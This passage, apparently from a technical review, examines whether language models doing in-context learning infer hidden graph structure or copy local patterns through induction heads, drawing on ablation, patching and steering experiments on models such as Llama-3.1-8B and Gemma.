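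Suppose a model always answers with one of two labels and picks the right one 85% of the time. If damage to the label-set step means the model gives one of these labels only 20% of the time, accuracy falls to 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%. If damage to the mapping step leaves the model guessing between the two labels, accuracy falls to 50%, but every answer is still one of the labels. Yang and colleagues found this pattern, yet both steps belong to one Bayesian calculation. Kim likewise suggests that a schema may correspond to a posterior over types of task.

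Learned optimisation can produce the same pattern. A classifier fitted by gradient descent can have a bias for each word, which rises when that word appears as an answer, and separate weights that connect the input to the answer. Removing the biases would impair label choice, while removing the weights would impair the mapping. With shuffled text, gradient descent could learn something useful only in the biases.

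The hypothesis that models combine a store of tasks with a separate learner makes a stronger prediction: the double dissociation described earlier, here between familiar tasks and new mappings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, removing recognition heads harmed familiar labels much more than numbers, as the loss of a store might. But those heads had been selected for their effect on the familiar words, and removing learning heads harmed performance with both kinds of label. A sharper experiment would select heads on one set of tasks, ablate them on others, and compare the logits of the right and wrong labels for familiar and arbitrary mappings.

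## Do language models infer hidden structure or copy local patterns?

A model can sometimes continue a prompt correctly without representing the structure that generated it. Suppose 16 unrelated words are placed on a four-by-four grid, and the prompt lists the words visited on a random walk between neighbours, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane". Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation.

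Here the task is the graph, meaning the words and the connections between them. A Bayesian predictor would weigh the possible graphs and might favour a connection that had not yet appeared. Learned optimisation would improve an estimate of the graph as the walk continued. Retrieval could supply at most a familiar shape, because the model can't have learned a random arrangement of words during pretraining. But an induction head could also predict a valid next word by finding an earlier "apple" and copying the word that followed it, which is always a neighbour of "apple" in the graph.

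### A grid in the residual stream

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B walks of this kind. They averaged the residual stream over recent occurrences of each word, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They also measured the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

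where $h_i$ is the average state for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. If the model builds a map of the graph and predicts from it, the energy should fall before the predictions improve. Copying doesn't require a map.

With enough context, the two leading components showed a recognisable grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability on valid neighbours) began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly minimises this energy, which would be a form of learned optimisation.

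They compared the model's accuracy curve with two simple copying strategies, which succeed after a word has appeared once or twice in the context. Neither matched the curve, which rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out copying that is perfect after one or two appearances, but an induction head might need more repetitions to assign the right word a high probability. On hexagonal graphs, the model generally did worse than both strategies, so its accuracy there is no evidence that it did more than copy.

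Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary intervention. They changed the last word's leading components to match those of another word, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. If the components hold the coordinates that the model uses, it should be. On the grid, the top prediction was such a neighbour 17% of the time with no change, 57% with two components changed, and 68% with three.

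This shows that later computation depends on the components, but copying could also explain the result. Changing the components may cause later layers to process "apple" as if it were "sand", and an induction head would then copy the words that followed "sand".

### Removing the copying heads

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested the copying explanation on the same model and grid. Besides induction heads, copying needs the earlier heads that supply them with the preceding word, known as previous-token heads. If copying produces the correct answers, removing either kind should lower accuracy much more than removing random heads. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by their attention on repeated random text and replaced the outputs of the top heads with zeros. Approximate accuracies late in a 1,400-word walk were:

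| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |

The model therefore relies heavily on these heads. Removing previous-token heads disrupted the grid in the PCA plot. The grid remained visible without induction heads, so the geometry alone does not produce accurate predictions.

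Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of copying. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state therefore contains information about all its neighbours. To test whether this is enough to produce a grid, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

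A ring of 16 words shows why this works. Any arrangement of values around the ring is a sum of waves, and adding the neighbours' average multiplies a wave that repeats *k* times around the ring by

$$1 + \cos(2\pi k/16)$$

This factor is 1.92 for the smoothest wave, 1 for a wave that repeats four times and 0 for one that alternates at every word. PCA therefore finds the smoothest sine and cosine waves, which are the coordinates of a circle. Park and colleagues prove that states have the same leading components if they minimise the Dirichlet energy without collapsing to a point, so we can't use a PCA plot to tell energy minimisation from simple mixing.

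The by-product explanation is incomplete, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only much later. Copying may not explain all of the accuracy either. The model still reached 40% without its top 32 induction heads, while spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score 19%. Weaker induction heads or another mechanism could account for the difference.

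### Removing the geometry

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the geometry instead of the heads. Ten walks over the same arrangement of words yielded three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation in the leading components. Deleting these directions should lower accuracy if the model uses the geometry, and do little harm if the geometry is a by-product. Deleting them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

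Removing the top 32 previous-token heads, which Ransome calls "copy heads", lowered accuracy to 28%. Deleting the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads help the model. This is compatible with Arditi's ablations, although Ransome wrongly reports that removing induction heads had destroyed the geometry.

The deleted directions clearly affect the model's output. But they also distinguish the words from one another, so deleting them also removes information about which word the model is reading and which came before it. An induction head needs that information even if nothing in the model represents a grid. Deleting random directions is a weak control because they contain almost none of that information.

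Ransome's other results suggest a better control, which is to delete the directions found when the same words are arranged differently. Those directions were almost unrelated to the current graph's, so deleting them would remove information about the same words without targeting the current graph. If this did much less harm than deleting the current graph's directions, the arrangement itself would probably matter.

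### Predictions that copying should get wrong

Copying depends on the current word, whereas a map of the graph should remain useful after an interruption. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. In one condition, the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The models reliably gave valid neighbours in the first condition but struggled in the second, even though their internal geometry matched the graph equally well in both.

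This favours copying as the main source of the immediate answers. In a second test, the prompt gave a walk followed by examples of a rule such as "move two places down the grid". These pairs are never adjacent in the walk, so copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence can't solve the task. The models were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid. Copying the word two places after an earlier occurrence would be right about 11% of the time, so the models may have used the wider layout to some extent. When the prompt stated the coordinates, some models were right more than 75% of the time, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

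*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) likewise tests two-step predictions because a model can solve the one-step version by copying. It leaves out line-shaped graphs, on which a model could sometimes succeed by repeating the word from two positions earlier.

Another approach is to withhold a connection from the prompt. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16 grid positions four related words, such as animals. At each step of a walk on the grid, the prompt gave Gemma-2-27B one of the current position's four words at random. The researchers withheld certain word pairs whose positions were neighbours. Exact copying should give these pairs no advantage, while inferring the hidden grid should give them one.

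The model still favoured words from neighbouring positions when it had not seen the pairs, though less strongly. This result rules out only the copying of exact pairs. The words at each position have similar meanings, so an attention head that matches categories, like the one Olsson and colleagues found, could make "fork" more likely after "dog" once the model has seen "cat → spoon". Hosseini and colleagues made no causal interventions, so they could not test which mechanism the model used.

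### Patching a grid into a ring

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish inferring hidden structure from copying local patterns by intervening on the model. They arranged words on a four-by-four grid or a 16-word ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of 1,400-word prompts, one from each graph, that ended with the same word. They copied the residual stream at the final position from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards the final word's neighbours in the donor graph. They calculated this preference as the average logit of those neighbours minus that of the word's neighbours in the receiving graph.

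They also scored "held-out" connections separately. By their reasoning, a belief about the graph should favour its neighbours even where the prompt never showed the connection, while a record of observed transitions should not. The results from 200 pairs were:

| Layer patched (of 32) | Patch score | Held-out contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

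Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret the positive values in late layers as evidence that the patch carries more than a replay of observed transitions. However, their appendix defines a held-out connection as one missing from the *receiving* prompt. The donor prompt almost certainly included these connections, since a 1,400-word walk on a grid with 24 connections crosses each one about 58 times on average. The model could therefore have copied the right neighbours from the donor prompt, and the patched state could have carried them over.

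The late patches are weak evidence for inference. Both prompts end with the same word, so a patch would have the same effect whether it transferred a belief about the graph or a finished list of likely next words. At layer 16, where a finished list is less likely, the patch already moved the overall preference by 0.598, but the held-out contrast was still clearly negative.

A stronger experiment would withhold a connection from both prompts and end them with different words, so that a transferred graph and a transferred answer would favour different neighbours. The walks would also have to be short, because after a long walk a good Bayesian predictor might reasonably conclude that the withheld connection doesn't exist. If a word has four neighbours and the walk leaves it 20 times, the chance of never stepping to a particular one by luck is only 0.3%.

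### Steering and the energy measure

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also subtracted the average state in ring prompts from the average state in grid prompts and added the resulting vector to new ring prompts. If the model represents the kind of graph along this direction, the vector should shift the model's predictions towards grid neighbours, including neighbours that never appeared in the ring prompt. At a strength of 5, the vector recovered 0.449 of the difference between the two prompts, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector built from shuffled graph labels gave −0.006. A negative strength reversed the effect.

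These controls show that the direction is specific to the difference between grid and ring prompts. But a vector that only erased the preference for the ring, without creating one for the grid, could also produce a score near 0.5. The appendix also reports that held-out connections were much harder to steer, the opposite of what a general belief in a grid should produce.

The energy measure supports the inference account even less. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a version of the Dirichlet energy that divides the differences between neighbours by the overall spread of the states. On their account, this energy should fall as the model learns the graph. It rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 words, with a reported uncertainty of 0.076. They present this shift as support, but the rise is too small to count as a real change and there is no sign of the predicted fall.

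Simple mixing could produce values of this size. On a 16-word ring, unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07, and adding to each vector 0.3 times the average of its neighbours would lower the score to about 0.79. The states were therefore somewhat ring-like at both lengths, but no more so at the longer one.

When Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from both graphs in one prompt, they reported both shapes in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would blend the shapes. However, principal components are perpendicular by construction, and the researchers leave measuring the angles between the subspaces to future work. They conclude that copying and structure inference operate together. That may be right, but they did not remove any heads, which would have helped show whether the patched signal depends on copying.

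### Examples and steering as additive pushes

Bigelow and colleagues offer another kind of evidence for the Bayesian account. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how someone with a particular trait or belief would answer yes-or-no questions. They tested five traits and beliefs, including narcissism and moral nihilism. "Yes" was the matching answer to half the questions, so the model could not succeed by copying a fixed answer and had to relate its answers to the content of the questions.

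In the formula introduced earlier, the log-odds of the target personality are $a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ after *N* examples at steering strength *m*. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior. The formula predicts that the probability of the target personality follows an S-shaped curve as either $m$ or $N^{1-\alpha}$ increases, and both curves appeared in the results. Across the five datasets, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the formula.

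An S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence. With two possible answers, the model's final step computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

where the *z*'s are logits. Anything that pushes the logit difference steadily in one direction will produce an S-shaped curve, even a vector that simply promotes the word "yes". The fitted exponent also allows the formula to match curves that rise at different rates.

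Such fits can mislead, as in the study by Kowalyshyn and colleagues. They adapted the formula to their graphs by giving the grid a lower prior than the ring because the grid has more connections to describe. Their fit did favour a lower prior for the grid, and they argue that copying would not produce this difference. But a 1,400-word walk includes each ordered pair of neighbours about 44 times on a ring and 29 times on a grid, so a model that copies should also learn the ring faster. In one condition, the fitted prior also reached the limit of its allowed range.

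The stronger test in Bigelow and colleagues' work concerns examples and steering together. If they add in log-odds, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. A rival hypothesis might be that steering makes each example more persuasive, multiplying the evidence term by 1 + 0.5*m*. The two hypotheses agree at steering strengths of 0 and 1, but differ elsewhere:

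| Steering strength | Examples needed if steering adds to the log-odds | Examples needed if steering multiplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 | 144 |
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |

The additive formula predicted these crossover points well, with correlations of 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This result is harder to explain by the shape of the output function, because one set of fitted parameters has to account for every combination of examples and steering.

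Additivity is also relevant to learned optimisation. If steering changed an estimate that later layers kept fitting to the examples, more examples should usually correct more of the change, so the shift in log-odds should shrink as *N* grows. In the additive formula, the shift does not shrink. Long prompts are a poor test of this because the model nearly always gives the matching answer, so even a large change in log-odds barely alters the probability.

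The joint prediction doesn't require Bayesian inference either. If the examples and the steering vector both push the residual stream along one direction, and later layers read that direction linearly, their effects will add regardless of how the model processed the examples. A changed prior and a fixed amount of extra evidence also have the same effect in the formula. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can hide abrupt switches in individual ones. The formula failed at large steering strengths, where the model's answers drifted towards 50%.

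### One patched word, two orderings

*Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested whether a model applies the structure given in its prompt or one stored in its weights. The prompts declared a new order for the days of the week and asked which day came a certain number of steps after a given day. At one layer, David and Fomin replaced the model's state at the given day's name with its state for another day, taken from the same context.

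Suppose the patch replaces Friday with Monday. A model that retrieves the stored calendar should answer "Tuesday" whatever order the prompt gives. A model that applies the prompt's order to the substituted day should answer with whichever day follows Monday in that order. Across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders, Gemma-31B always gave the next day in the scrambled order. When the prompt used the normal calendar, the corresponding patch always produced the next day in the normal order. A random vector of the same length produced the predicted answer 14% of the time, which is chance level.

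This is good evidence against a fixed calendar lookup and shows that the model uses the patched state to find an answer. It is weaker evidence against copying. The prompt lists the days in the new order, so an induction head could match the patched state to "Monday" in the list and copy the next entry. The donor state also came from a prompt with the same ordering, so it may already have contained information about which day comes next. Patching a state from a prompt with the normal calendar order into the scrambled one would avoid this second problem.

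In a second, more informative patch, David and Fomin replaced the model's state at the number in questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?". If the model only copies the next entry, changing the number should not produce a day several steps away. The answer changed to the day given by the new number in every case for Gemma-12B and Gemma-31B, and in 96% of cases for Qwen-27B.

Plain successor copying can't explain this, but the model could still be counting along the written list without representing the order as a map. The test also covered only questions the model answered correctly with both numbers. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-31B correctly answered 57% of questions about the new order, averaged over one to six steps.

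The result also depends on the model. Smaller models showed only a partial or shallow switch between orderings, and Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the dispute over graph walks, did not form a usable representation of the new order.
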